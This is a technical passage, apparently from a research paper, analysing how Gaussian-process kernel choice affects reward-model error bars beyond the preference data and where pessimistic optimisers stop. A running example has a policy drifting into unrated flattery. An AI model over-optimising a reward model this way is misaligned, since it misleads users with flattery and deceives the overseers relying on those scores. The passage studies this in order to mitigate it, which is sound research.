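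The shape of $g$ explains most of the results below. For the exponential kernel, $g$ starts at its maximum and decays, so a new shock moves the reward at once. For $\nu=3/2$ the effect starts at zero and peaks 0.58 length-scales later, and for $\nu=5/2$ it peaks after 0.89 length-scales. Under a smooth kernel, the old data therefore still predict the reward well until the effect of new shocks has built up over some distance.

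Anyone who knows the reward up to $x=0$ also knows the shocks up to $x=0$. For $\nu=3/2$, for example, the equations in Waxman and colleagues amount to

$$r''(x)+2\lambda r'(x)+\lambda^2 r(x)=\text{white noise},$$

and the left-hand side depends only on the reward near $x$. The prediction at $h$ can therefore use every shock before 0 and none after it. Bingham (2021), in *Prediction theory in continuous time*, credits Joseph Doob's 1953 textbook with the general result: the variance of the prediction error is the integral of the squared response from zero up to the prediction distance. With the Matérn response, and as a share of the prior variance, this is

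$$\frac{s^2(h)}{\sigma_f^2}=\frac{\int_0^h u^{2\nu-1}e^{-2\lambda u}\,du}{\int_0^\infty u^{2\nu-1}e^{-2\lambda u}\,du}=P(2\nu,\,2\lambda h),$$

where $P$ is the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, which most numerical libraries include. For the exponential kernel it reduces to $1-e^{-2h/\ell}$, and for $\nu=3/2$ to $1-e^{-a}(1+a+a^2/2)$ with $a=2\sqrt3\,h/\ell$.

The square root gives the error bar as a fraction of its prior size:

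| Distance past the data | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25\,\ell$ | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0 |
| $0.5\,\ell$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $\ell$ | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0 |
| $2\,\ell$ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 |

Half a length-scale past the last rated response, the exponential kernel's error bar is at 80% of its maximum, while the $\nu=5/2$ kernel's is at only 28%. At two length-scales, the error bars of the three Matérn kernels barely differ.

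Comparisons give the same table as scores here. They determine the reward only up to an additive constant, but the average reward over an infinite stretch of data equals the prior mean of zero, which fixes the constant. The reward of a reference response inside the data is then known, so the error bar on the policy's advantage over that response equals the error bar at $h$.

### Near the edge and further out

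Very close to the data, the exponential factor in the integral is nearly 1, and the formula becomes a power of the distance:

$$\frac{s(h)}{\sigma_f}\approx\frac{(2\lambda h)^{\nu}}{\sqrt{\Gamma(2\nu+1)}}.$$

At a small distance $h$ from the data, the error bar grows like $h^\nu$, so doubling $h$ multiplies it by 1.4 for the exponential kernel ($\nu=1/2$), 2.8 for $\nu=3/2$ and 5.7 for $\nu=5/2$. Smoother kernels give error bars that grow by larger factors but are much smaller near the data. At a hundredth of a length-scale, the three error bars are 0.14, 0.0026 and 0.00004 of their prior value.

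$P(2\nu,2\lambda h)$ is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution with mean $\ell\sqrt{\nu/2}$ and standard deviation $\ell/2$. The variance therefore stays low up to a distance of about $\ell\sqrt{\nu/2}$, which is 0.5 length-scales for the exponential kernel, 0.87 for $\nu=3/2$ and 1.12 for $\nu=5/2$. It then rises to its prior value over roughly one length-scale, whatever the value of $\nu$. So a smoother kernel delays the rise but does not make it more gradual.

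The zone grows only with the square root of $\nu$, so postponing the rise for long requires a very smooth kernel. A zone of five length-scales requires $\nu=50$, and one of ten requires $\nu=200$. The popular choice $\nu=5/2$ therefore behaves very differently from the squared-exponential kernel outside the data, even though the two kernels have similar correlations.

It also helps to see which features of the data the prediction uses. Waxman and colleagues describe a Matérn process with half-integer $\nu$ by its value and its first $\nu-1/2$ derivatives at the current point. Once these are fixed, everything further back is irrelevant. For the exponential kernel only the last reward matters. For $\nu=3/2$ the last reward and the slope matter, and the formula splits accordingly:

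$$\frac{s^2(h)}{\sigma_f^2}=1-\underbrace{(1+\lambda h)^2e^{-2\lambda h}}_{\text{value at }0}-\underbrace{(\lambda h)^2e^{-2\lambda h}}_{\text{slope at }0}.$$

A quarter of a length-scale beyond the data, knowing only the last reward would reduce the error bar to 0.37, and knowing the slope there as well reduces it to 0.24. With $\nu=5/2$, the curvature reduces it too. A squared-exponential process has derivatives of every order, and all of them help predict the reward farther out.

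### Why the squared-exponential column is zero

As $\nu$ grows, the low-variance zone extends without limit. Meronen and colleagues show the same effect in the response to a shock, which approaches a bell curve of fixed width whose centre moves off to infinity. In the limit, new shocks have no effect at any finite distance.

A condition due to Gábor Szegő gives the result directly. Bingham states it as a test of whether the past leaves anything to predict. The prediction error is positive only if

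$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\log S(\omega)}{1+\omega^2}\,d\omega>-\infty,$$

where $S$ is the spectral density from before. For a Matérn kernel, $\log S$ falls only like $-(2\nu+1)\log|\omega|$, and the integral is finite. For the squared-exponential kernel $\log S$ falls like $-\ell^2\omega^2/2$, which cancels the $\omega^2$ in the denominator, and the integral diverges. The error is then zero at every distance. Bingham calls such processes degenerate and unrealistic, because they leave "no room for new randomness".

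If $\log S$ falls like $-|\omega|^\eta$, the integral converges for $\eta<1$ and diverges for $\eta\ge1$. Exponential decay of the spectral density ($\eta=1$) is therefore the slowest decay of this form that makes the future predictable, which matches the boundary between analytic and non-analytic kernels.

### A few data points

No dataset fills a half-line, so the next table starts with one exact observation at 0 and shows how the uncertainty changes as observations further back are added. The last column repeats the values for a filled half-line.

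| Error bar at $h=\ell$ | Data at $0$ | Also at $-\ell/2$ | Also at $-\ell$ | Every $x\le0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu=1/2$ | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| $\nu=3/2$ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| $\nu=5/2$ | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0 |

For the exponential kernel, the extra observations don't change the error bar. For Matérn kernels of intermediate smoothness, they shrink it a little, mostly by giving a rough estimate of the slope. For the squared-exponential kernel, an observation two length-scales from the policy still reduces the error bar from 0.66 to 0.57, even when two other observations are closer. In the flattery example, this means that more ratings of completely plain responses would reduce the model's uncertainty about grovelling ones.

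Packing the observations closer to the edge shows how this continues. Karvonen, Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Taylor Expansion with Applications in Filtering and Differential Equations*, study Gaussian processes whose posterior mean is a Taylor polynomial when the data are exact derivatives at a point. The posterior variance is then the sum of the terms that the polynomial leaves out. Their main example is the kernel $\exp(\lambda xy)$, with $\lambda$ now a free constant. The squared-exponential kernel is that kernel with $\lambda=1/\ell^2$, multiplied by a Gaussian factor in each input:

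$$e^{-(x-y)^2/2\ell^2}=e^{-x^2/2\ell^2}\left(\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\frac{(xy)^p}{\ell^{2p}\,p!}\right)e^{-y^2/2\ell^2}.$$

The same argument therefore applies to it. Exact observations at $n$ points crowded together at 0 reveal the value and the first $n-1$ derivatives, which removes the first $n$ terms of the series. What remains is

$$\frac{s^2(h)}{\sigma_f^2}=e^{-h^2/\ell^2}\sum_{p\ge n}\frac{(h/\ell)^{2p}}{p!}=P\!\left(n,\frac{h^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

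This is the incomplete gamma function again, with the number of observations $n$ in place of the smoothness parameter. The low-variance zone extends to about $\ell\sqrt n$. With ten exact observations at the edge of the data, the error bar is 0.0003 of its prior value one length-scale away, 0.09 at two and 0.64 at three. A hundred observations would extend the zone to about ten length-scales. A Matérn kernel's zone stops at $\ell\sqrt{\nu/2}$ no matter how many observations there are.

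With a finite dataset, the error bar for each of these kernels returns to its prior value far enough from the data, and it does so fastest for the squared-exponential kernel. Past the edge of that kernel's zone, the shortfall in its variance shrinks roughly like $e^{-h^2/\ell^2}$, against $e^{-2h/\ell}$ for the exponential kernel. The squared-exponential kernel's error bar therefore recovers with distance from a fixed dataset, but at a fixed distance it shrinks towards zero as more data are added. Over-optimisation looks more like the second case, because developers tend to add preference data faster than they widen its range.

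### Data in one corner

Karvonen and Oates give the fullest account of the problem in more than one dimension. They place a grid of exact observations in one corner of the square $[-2,2]^2$. The corner, $[1,2]^2$, is a sixteenth of the area. They then compute the posterior variance across the whole square with a length-scale of 2. Under the Matérn kernels with $\nu=1/2$ and $\nu=3/2$, the variance rises quickly outside the corner. Under the squared-exponential kernel, it is much smaller across the whole square and practically zero on $[0,1]^2$, which contains no data. Adding observations inside $[1,2]^2$ rapidly lowers the squared-exponential variance everywhere, even though the opposite corner of the square is more than two length-scales from the nearest observation.

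Their first theorem puts a number on this in one dimension. For any $n$ distinct points in an interval $[a,b]$, exact observations and $\sigma_f=1$, the squared-exponential kernel satisfies

$$\sup_{x\in[a,b]}s^2(x)\le 2\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(b-a)}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}.$$

The bound does not depend on where in the interval the points are. For n points on an interval two length-scales wide, it equals $2\cdot8^n/n!$. Up to 19 points, this exceeds the prior variance, so the bound is useless. At 30 points, it limits the error bar to 0.3% of its prior value over the whole interval, even if all 30 lie within a hundredth of a length-scale of one end.

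The proof relies on the worst-case reading of the error bar. Under that reading, the error bar is no larger than the worst error of any other weighted sum of the data, such as a polynomial drawn through the points. The polynomial's error is at most the largest $n$-th derivative times $(b-a)^n/n!$. For a function of norm 1 under the squared-exponential kernel, the $n$-th derivative grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{n!}$, up to a constant to the power $n$, so the bound shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n!}$, again up to a constant to the power $n$.

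In $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires the dataset to contain a grid with $m$ values along each axis, and $m$ replaces $n$. A square two length-scales wide needs a 30-by-30 grid, or 900 points, for a similar guarantee. Karvonen and Oates suspect that some form of the bound holds for almost any arrangement of points, but say that a proof looks difficult. Without a grid, they still show that the variance tends to zero on every bounded region if the data become dense in some open set, however small, but not how fast.

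An exception occurs when all the data lie on the zero set of a polynomial, such as a plane or a sphere. The variance at any point off that set then stays above some positive bound, however much data is added on the set. This is because the polynomial times a Gaussian factor belongs to the kernel's function space and vanishes at every data point, so the data can never rule it out. The variance can collapse in every direction only if the data spread in every direction, which high-dimensional features may or may not do.

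Matérn kernels obey the opposite kind of theorem, a lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the distance from a point to its nearest observation, with $\delta\le1$. Then in any number of dimensions

$$s(x)\ge C\,\delta^{\nu},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the kernel but not on the data, the point or the noise. The exponent is the one from the half-line calculation, so that calculation gave the typical growth near the edge of the data and not an accident of one dimension. The proof places a bump of radius $\delta$ in the gap around $x$. The bump is zero at every observation, its norm under a Matérn kernel is finite, and the error bar has to allow for it. Under the squared-exponential kernel the bump has infinite norm, because it is not analytic.

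The theorems extend to other stationary kernels, with the result depending on how fast the spectral density decays. If the decay is exponential or faster, the variance vanishes everywhere once data fill any open region. The inverse quadratic kernel, $(1+h^2/\ell^2)^{-1}$, falls in this class despite its heavy tail. The Gevrey kernels lie between it and the Matérn family. Karvonen and Oates use this name for the infinitely differentiable but non-analytic kernels with $S(\omega)\propto\exp(-\rho|\omega|^\eta)$ and $\eta<1$. Their variance also stays positive away from the data, but the guaranteed minimum has the form $\exp(-c\,\delta^{-\kappa})$, with positive constants $c$ and $\kappa$, which is extremely small when $\delta$ is small. According to Karvonen and Oates, fitting the length-scale to the data does not help the analytic kernels, because it changes the rate of decay inside and outside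 the data alike.

### Empty balls and screening

Two older literatures cover parts of this. One is on the design of computer experiments, in which engineers choose where to run a computationally demanding simulation next. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) defines the no-empty-ball property, under which the posterior variance at a point tends to zero only if every ball around that point, however small, eventually contains an observation.

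Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, prove that a stationary kernel has the property if $1/S(\omega)$ grows no faster than a polynomial. That covers the Matérn family, including the exponential kernel. They also prove that the squared-exponential kernel lacks the property. They leave open which condition is both necessary and sufficient. The polynomial condition is not necessary, because the lower bound for Gevrey kernels shows that they have the property too.

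The no-empty-ball property matters because the search algorithms in these papers use the error bar to choose where to look. Expected improvement, the best-known rule, evaluates the point with the largest expected gain over the best value so far. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2011) recounts that if the kernel has the property and the objective has finite norm, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point, including the optimum. The convergence proof in *Relaxed Gaussian process interpolation* (2022), for a variant of the method, requires the same assumption. Without the property, the error bar can vanish over a region that the search has never visited. A team that used a squared-exponential model to choose which responses to send to raters would run the same risk, since the error bar could be close to zero for a kind of flattery that no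 rater had scored.

The other literature is geostatistics, where distant measurements can be ignored if nearby ones make them redundant, which is called the screening effect. Stein (2011), in *When does the screening effect hold?*, makes this precise by moving some observations ever closer to the point of interest and asking whether the distant ones still reduce the error by a noticeable fraction. Screening mainly requires the spectral density $S$ to change slowly at high frequencies, meaning that for any fixed shift $v$, the ratio $S(\omega+v)/S(\omega)$ tends to 1 as $\omega$ grows. Every Matérn kernel satisfies this, but the squared-exponential kernel does not, because its ratio tends to zero for any positive shift.

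In one dimension, screening is exact for the exponential kernel, so its row in the table of scarce data never changes. Differentiable processes need more than one nearby point for screening. In Stein's example with $\nu=3/2$, one observation is very close to the target and another is $1/\lambda$ away, about 0.58 length-scales. However close the near observation is, the distant one still cuts the error variance by 30%, because it provides information about the slope that one nearby point cannot. A second nearby observation gives the slope directly and makes the distant one useless. Stein conjectures that on a line a process with $p$ derivatives needs $p+1$ nearby points. A squared-exponential process has infinitely many derivatives, so by this reasoning no finite number of nearby ratings would make the distant ones redundant.

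### Ill-conditioning and the nugget

The small variance also explains why computers struggle to invert the squared-exponential kernel matrix. The condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures how much it magnifies rounding errors when a computer solves equations with it. Karvonen and Oates show that for any stationary kernel and exact data, adding a point $z_{n+1}$ to $n$ others gives

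$$\mathrm{cond}(K_{n+1})\ge\frac{\sigma_f^2}{s_n^2(z_{n+1})},$$

where $s_n^2(z_{n+1})$ is the posterior variance at the new point before anyone observes it. If the model is almost certain of the reward at $z_{n+1}$ already, the new row of the matrix is almost a combination of the old ones. The condition number of a squared-exponential matrix therefore grows at least factorially. With 21 points in an interval half a length-scale wide it exceeds $10^{24}$, and double-precision arithmetic copes with about $10^{16}$.

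The artificial noise that software adds as a repair, called a nugget, is a small constant on the diagonal of $K$. With a nugget $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_f=1$, the condition number is at most $(n+\sigma_n^2)/\sigma_n^2$, so even a nugget of $10^{-6}$ makes a thousand points manageable. Karvonen and Oates give the default nugget as $10^{-8}$ in GPy and $10^{-6}$ in GPyTorch, two popular packages. They object to changing a model only so that a computer can run it, when a rougher kernel would hardly need the change.

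A nugget always widens the error bar, but these defaults widen it very little. With $\sigma_f=1$, they correspond to raters who reproduce their scores to within a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the prior standard deviation.

### Noisy ratings

Real rater noise is much larger, and it widens the squared-exponential error bar far more than the exponential one. With exact observations at $0$, $-\ell/2$ and $-\ell$, the squared-exponential prediction at $h=\ell$ gives the scores weights of 2.3, $-2.7$ and 1.1. These large weights extrapolate by amplifying differences between neighbouring scores, including differences caused by noise. The exponential kernel places a weight of 0.37 on the nearest score and zero on the others. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of $\sigma_f$, the squared-exponential error bar rises from 0.57 to 0.64, and the exponential one stays at 0.93.

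Noise makes high-order derivatives hard to estimate. Karvonen and colleagues show that when an observed derivative is noisy, part of the corresponding term remains in the variance. If the derivatives must instead come from noisy scores within a narrow range of width $w$, estimating the $p$-th one multiplies the noise by something like $w^{-p}$. The value, slope and perhaps curvature can still be estimated, but the rest of the Taylor series stays unknown.

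Noise makes an exact calculation possible for a more realistic dataset. Suppose that raters have scored responses all along the half-line up to 0, with 100 ratings per length-scale, and that the noise in each rating is as large as $\sigma_f$ itself. So many weak observations carry nearly the same information as a continuous record of the reward with white noise on top, for which the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out the best prediction in the 1940s. For the exponential kernel it gives

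$$\frac{s^2(h)}{\sigma_f^2}=e_0+(1-e_0)\left(1-e^{-2h/\ell}\right),\qquad e_0=\frac{\sqrt{1+2m}-1}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per length-scale multiplied by $\sigma_f^2/\sigma_n^2$, here 100, and $e_0$ is the share of the variance that remains at the edge of the data. The other Matérn kernels have longer formulas of the same kind, and the squared-exponential kernel needs a numerical solution. The error bars, again as fractions of the prior value, are:

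| Distance past the noisy data | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| $0.25\,\ell$ | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| $0.5\,\ell$ | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| $\ell$ | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The kernels are in the same order as before, but the gap between them is much narrower. One length-scale past the data, the squared-exponential error bar is now three quarters of its prior value, whereas it was zero with exact data. It is also wider than the $\nu=5/2$ error bar at that distance with exact data.

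More ratings slowly bring the problem back. With 10,000 ratings per length-scale, the squared-exponential error bar at $h=\ell$ falls from 0.76 to about 0.51, while the exponential one falls from 0.94 to 0.93. Karvonen and Oates's theorem on open regions also holds with noise, so the squared-exponential error bar eventually tends to zero. Their proof splits each of the large weights that a good extrapolation needs among many ratings of nearly identical responses, which averages the noise away. The Matérn lower bound holds with noise too, so the error bar cannot fall below it, however many ratings there are on one side of the edge.

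## Where a pessimistic optimiser stops

Error bars affect a policy only if the optimiser uses them. A pessimistic optimiser lowers each response's score according to how uncertain the reward model is about it. It moves past the data as long as the predicted reward rises faster than the penalty. In a full Gaussian process, the kernel determines both the predicted reward and the penalty.

### Ways to penalise uncertainty

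The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the error bar:

$$L(z)=\mu(z)-\kappa\,s(z).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how cautious the optimiser is. Under the worst-case reading of the error bar, if observations are exact and the true reward has a norm of at most $\kappa$, the response with the highest $L$ is at least as good as the best rated response. Under the probabilistic reading with $\kappa=1$, the true reward lies above $L$ with probability 84%, even for the response the optimiser picks, because the pick depends only on the data. Both guarantees fail if the kernel is wrong.

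The uncertainty term does not have to come from a Gaussian process. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the same form of bound for best-of-n sampling, but trains a small network to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's squared error on a new response replaces $s$.

A common alternative is to train several reward models with different random seeds and compare their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to combine the scores. Mean optimisation averages them, which is not pessimistic because one badly inflated score can still raise the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a weight times the variance of the scores from their average.

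Worst-case optimisation is close to a lower confidence bound if the ensemble behaves like independent draws from a Gaussian posterior. The lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding members therefore makes the rule more cautious, even though it has no explicit $\kappa$.

### Deriving the variance penalty

Coste and colleagues treat the weight on the variance as a free parameter. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a value for it in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They start from the usual KL-penalised objective, whose weight $\tau$ they write as $\beta$, and ask which single number should replace an uncertain reward.

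Let $p$ be the reward model's distribution for the reward of one response. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays $\tau$ for each nat of divergence between them. The effective reward is the worst that the adversary can do:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The minimum occurs at $Q(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}$, which tilts the distribution towards low rewards. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the tilt moves the mean down by $s^2/\tau$ and leaves the variance alone. A shift of $\delta$ has a divergence of $\delta^2/2s^2$, so the adversary pays $\tau\cdot s^2/2\tau^2=s^2/2\tau$. Therefore

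$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{\tau}+\frac{s^2}{2\tau}=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\tau}.$$

As $\tau$ grows, the adversary has less influence and $\tilde r$ tends to the mean. For an ensemble, $\tilde r$ tends to the lowest member's score as $\tau$ falls to zero. The mean and worst-case rules are therefore limits of the same formula, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation is its Gaussian case.

Both the size and the sign of the uncertainty term in this formula depend on modelling choices. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\tau$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, but they say that this is for simplicity and that the two can differ. They also show that a Bayesian argument, which treats "this response is optimal" as an event with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, gives $\mu+s^2/2\tau$, a bonus for uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward gives $\mu$, with no correction. The penalty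 therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary rather than from uncertainty alone.

It also assumes that $s^2$ is correct. Hahami and colleagues list calibration as a prerequisite, and suspect that tuning the weight by hand partly compensates for miscalibrated variances. A fixed weight of $1/2\tau$ removes that compensation. Because the formula squares the error bar, an error bar three times too small gives a penalty nine times too small. Half a length-scale past dense, exact data, the exponential kernel's penalty is about eight times that of the $\nu=5/2$ kernel, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer either kernel.

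Ensembles also have sampling error. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. A Gaussian process avoids this because it gives the variance in closed form.

The variance penalty has one practical advantage over the lower confidence bound. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so part of each response's variance may come from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Suppose this constant has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. If a response's own variance then rises from 0 to 0.25, the total standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.12. With $\kappa=1$, the lower confidence bound's penalty therefore increases by 0.12, compared with 0.5 without the constant. Under the variance penalty, the constant adds the same amount to every response's penalty, so it doesn't affect their ranking. *RewardUQ* addresses the problem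 in ensembles with a training term that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero. Measuring every reward relative to a reference response, as before, also removes the constant.

### The predicted reward past the data

The posterior mean beyond the edge of the data follows from the differential equation behind the filtered noise. Särkkä, Solin and Hartikainen, in *Spatio-Temporal Learning via Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, show how to derive such equations from a kernel's spectral density. For any half-integer $\nu$ the equation is

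$$\left(\frac{d}{dx}+\lambda\right)^{\nu+1/2} r(x)=\text{white noise},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}}{\ell}.$$

*Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* (2026) gives the same equation in matrix form, with the binomial coefficients of this power in the last row.

Dense, exact data up to $x=0$ fix the reward and its first $\nu-1/2$ derivatives there, and the shocks beyond 0 have mean zero. The prediction at distance $h$ therefore solves the equation with zero on the right-hand side:

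$$\mu(h)=e^{-\lambda h}\sum_{j=0}^{\nu-1/2}\frac{h^j}{j!}\left[\left(\frac{d}{dx}+\lambda\right)^{j} r\right]_{x=0}.$$

This is a decaying exponential times a polynomial. Writing $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the reward, slope and second derivative at the edge, the three common cases are

$$\nu=\tfrac12:\quad \mu=r_0\,e^{-\lambda h},$$

$$\nu=\tfrac32:\quad \mu=\big[r_0+(r_1+\lambda r_0)h\big]e^{-\lambda h},$$

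$$\nu=\tfrac52:\quad \mu=\Big[r_0+(r_1+\lambda r_0)h+\tfrac12(r_2+2\lambda r_1+\lambda^2 r_0)h^2\Big]e^{-\lambda h}.$$

With the exponential kernel, the prediction starts to fall back towards the prior mean of zero immediately beyond the edge of the data, however steeply the reward was rising there. The $\nu=3/2$ prediction continues with the same slope before it bends down, and the $\nu=5/2$ prediction also continues with the same curvature. An optimiser therefore tends to move further with a smoother kernel, because the prediction follows the upward trend for longer and the uncertainty penalty is smaller.

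### A worked example

This calculation uses a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and $\kappa=1$. It assumes that at the edge of the data the reward is 1, its slope is $1/\ell$ and its second derivative is zero. In the flattery example, raters like more flattery at every level they have seen, and the policy is about to exceed the most flattering rated response. Combining the predictions above with the variance formula for dense, exact data gives the lower confidence bound for the three Matérn kernels.

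With the same data, the squared-exponential error bar is zero, so the bound equals the predicted reward. The last column therefore covers a less extreme case, in which the squared-exponential model is given only the reward, slope and second derivative at the edge, the same three values that the $\nu=5/2$ kernel uses.

| Distance past the data | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ | Squared-exponential, three facts |
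|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $0.1\,\ell$ | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| $0.25\,\ell$ | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| $0.5\,\ell$ | −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.39 |
| $\ell$ | −0.56 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 1.23 |

The optimiser stops where its column is highest. With the exponential kernel this is at the edge, where the value is 1.00. With $\nu=3/2$ it is about $0.04\,\ell$ past the edge (1.015), and with $\nu=5/2$ about $0.23\,\ell$ past it (1.13). With the squared-exponential kernel and only three facts, the optimiser stops $0.64\,\ell$ past the edge (1.41). If the squared-exponential kernel is instead given dense, exact data, the penalty is zero at every distance, whatever the value of $\kappa$, and the optimiser stops only where the extrapolated reward peaks.

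The order follows from how fast the gain and the penalty grow near the edge. An upward trend raises the reward in proportion to $h$, while the error bar grows like $h^\nu$. For $\nu=1/2$ the penalty behaves like $\sqrt h$, which exceeds any multiple of $h$ when $h$ is small enough, so the optimiser stops at the edge for every positive $\kappa$ and every finite slope. For $\nu$ above 1 the penalty initially grows more slowly than the gain, so with a positive slope the optimiser always goes at least a little way past the data.

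Raising $\kappa$ helps less for smoother kernels. If the penalty is a multiple of $\kappa h^\nu$, the stopping distance shrinks roughly as $\kappa^{-1/(\nu-1)}$, which is $\kappa^{-2}$ for $\nu=3/2$ and $\kappa^{-2/3}$ for $\nu=5/2$. In the example, doubling $\kappa$ moves the stop from $0.04\,\ell$ to $0.014\,\ell$ for $\nu=3/2$ and from $0.23\,\ell$ to $0.15\,\ell$ for $\nu=5/2$.

The variance penalty is even weaker close to the data, because squaring a small error bar makes it smaller. The penalty grows like $h^{2\nu}$. With $\tau=0.2$, the formula of Hahami and colleagues gives the variance a weight of 2.5, and the effective reward peaks at $0.11\,\ell$ for $\nu=3/2$ and $0.30\,\ell$ for $\nu=5/2$. With $\tau=0.01$, the weight is 20 times as large, at 50, and the peaks move to $0.03\,\ell$ and $0.14\,\ell$, so the distance for the smoother kernel only roughly halves.

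Noisy ratings make the kernels more alike here too. Where the optimiser stops depends on how much the error bar increases past the edge, rather than on its size at the edge. With 100 ratings per length-scale and noise as large as the prior standard deviation, the increase over the first quarter of a length-scale is 0.33 for the exponential kernel, 0.23 for $\nu=3/2$, 0.19 for $\nu=5/2$ and 0.13 for the squared-exponential. A reward with a slope of $1/\ell$ gains 0.25 over the same distance. Only the exponential kernel's penalty outweighs that gain, but the others come much closer than with exact ratings.

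### If the true reward turns down

Now suppose that the edge of the data is also where readers start to notice the flattery. Beyond it the true reward falls as fast as it had been rising, so that it equals $1-h/\ell$. No rating reveals this, and each optimiser stops where it did before:

| Kernel | Stops at | Predicted reward | Error bar | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu=1/2$ | $0$ | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
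| $\nu=3/2$ | $0.04\,\ell$ | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| $\nu=5/2$ | $0.23\,\ell$ | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Squared-exponential, three facts | $0.64\,\ell$ | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The $\nu=3/2$ prediction is wrong by 3.6 error bars, the $\nu=5/2$ prediction by 6.7 and the squared-exponential prediction by nearly 13. With $\nu=5/2$, the lower confidence bound on the reward is 1.13, which is higher than the reward of the best rated response, but the true reward has dropped to 0.77. The loss under $\nu=3/2$ is small because the optimiser hardly moves.

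The loss relative to the edge grows like $h$, so the comparison between powers of $h$ applies again. The exponential error bar is larger than the loss up to $0.92\,\ell$. The $\nu=3/2$ error bar is smaller than the loss up to $0.34\,\ell$, then roughly equals it for a short distance. The $\nu=5/2$ error bar is always smaller than the loss.

If the true reward turns down more gently, overshooting does less damage, but the exponential optimiser misses some improvement. When the slope stays continuous and only the second derivative jumps, to $-10/\ell^2$, the true reward peaks at 1.05, a tenth of a length-scale past the data. The $\nu=5/2$ optimiser overshoots and ends at 0.97, the $\nu=3/2$ optimiser ends at 1.03, and the exponential one stays at 1.00. If the reward never turns down, the exponential optimiser misses all the available improvement.

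### Far from the data

In a full Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, both the error bar and the posterior mean's return to the prior mean stop the optimiser. With $\kappa=0$, an optimiser in the example would still stop where the mean peaks, which is at the edge for $\nu=1/2$, at $0.21\,\ell$ for $\nu=3/2$ and at $0.43\,\ell$ for $\nu=5/2$. Several length-scales out, the mean is 0 and the error bar is 1, so the lower confidence bound is about −1 and the optimiser avoids very unusual responses.

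How safe this is depends on what the prior mean represents. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) argues that the uncertainty of a single score is ill-defined, because comparisons do not fix the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. A prior mean of zero sets that level by pulling the average reward of the rated responses close to zero. A model that returns to the prior mean therefore predicts that a response very unlike the rated ones is about as good as their average, which is too high for a page of gibberish.

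The prediction can even lead a pessimistic optimiser to choose strange responses. Suppose $\kappa=1$ and the best response near the data has a reward and a lower confidence bound of −1.5. A response far from the data has a lower confidence bound of −1, so the optimiser chooses it instead. A low enough prior mean or a large enough $\kappa$ prevents this, but the preference data cannot determine either value.

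### Rewards from a network, error bars from a kernel

Developers often want to keep the predictions of a reward model they have already trained and add only an error bar. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) do this in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*. They place a Gaussian process on the network's activations, the outputs of its individual units, and set the prior mean equal to the network's own function. The observed values then match the prior mean exactly, so the correction to the posterior mean is zero everywhere and the network's predictions don't change. The data affect only the variance, which the method carries forward through the remaining layers. Bergna and colleagues tested the method on regression, classification, image segmentation and language modelling.

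With a stationary kernel on the reward, the error bar never exceeds $\sigma_f$, so a pessimistic optimiser's penalty never exceeds $\kappa\sigma_f$. The predicted reward in such a hybrid has no similar limit because, unlike in a full Gaussian process, it does not return to a constant prior mean away from the data. Once the network predicts a gain of more than $\kappa\sigma_f$ over the edge of the data, the lower confidence bound is higher at the distant response than at the edge under every stationary kernel, however rough.

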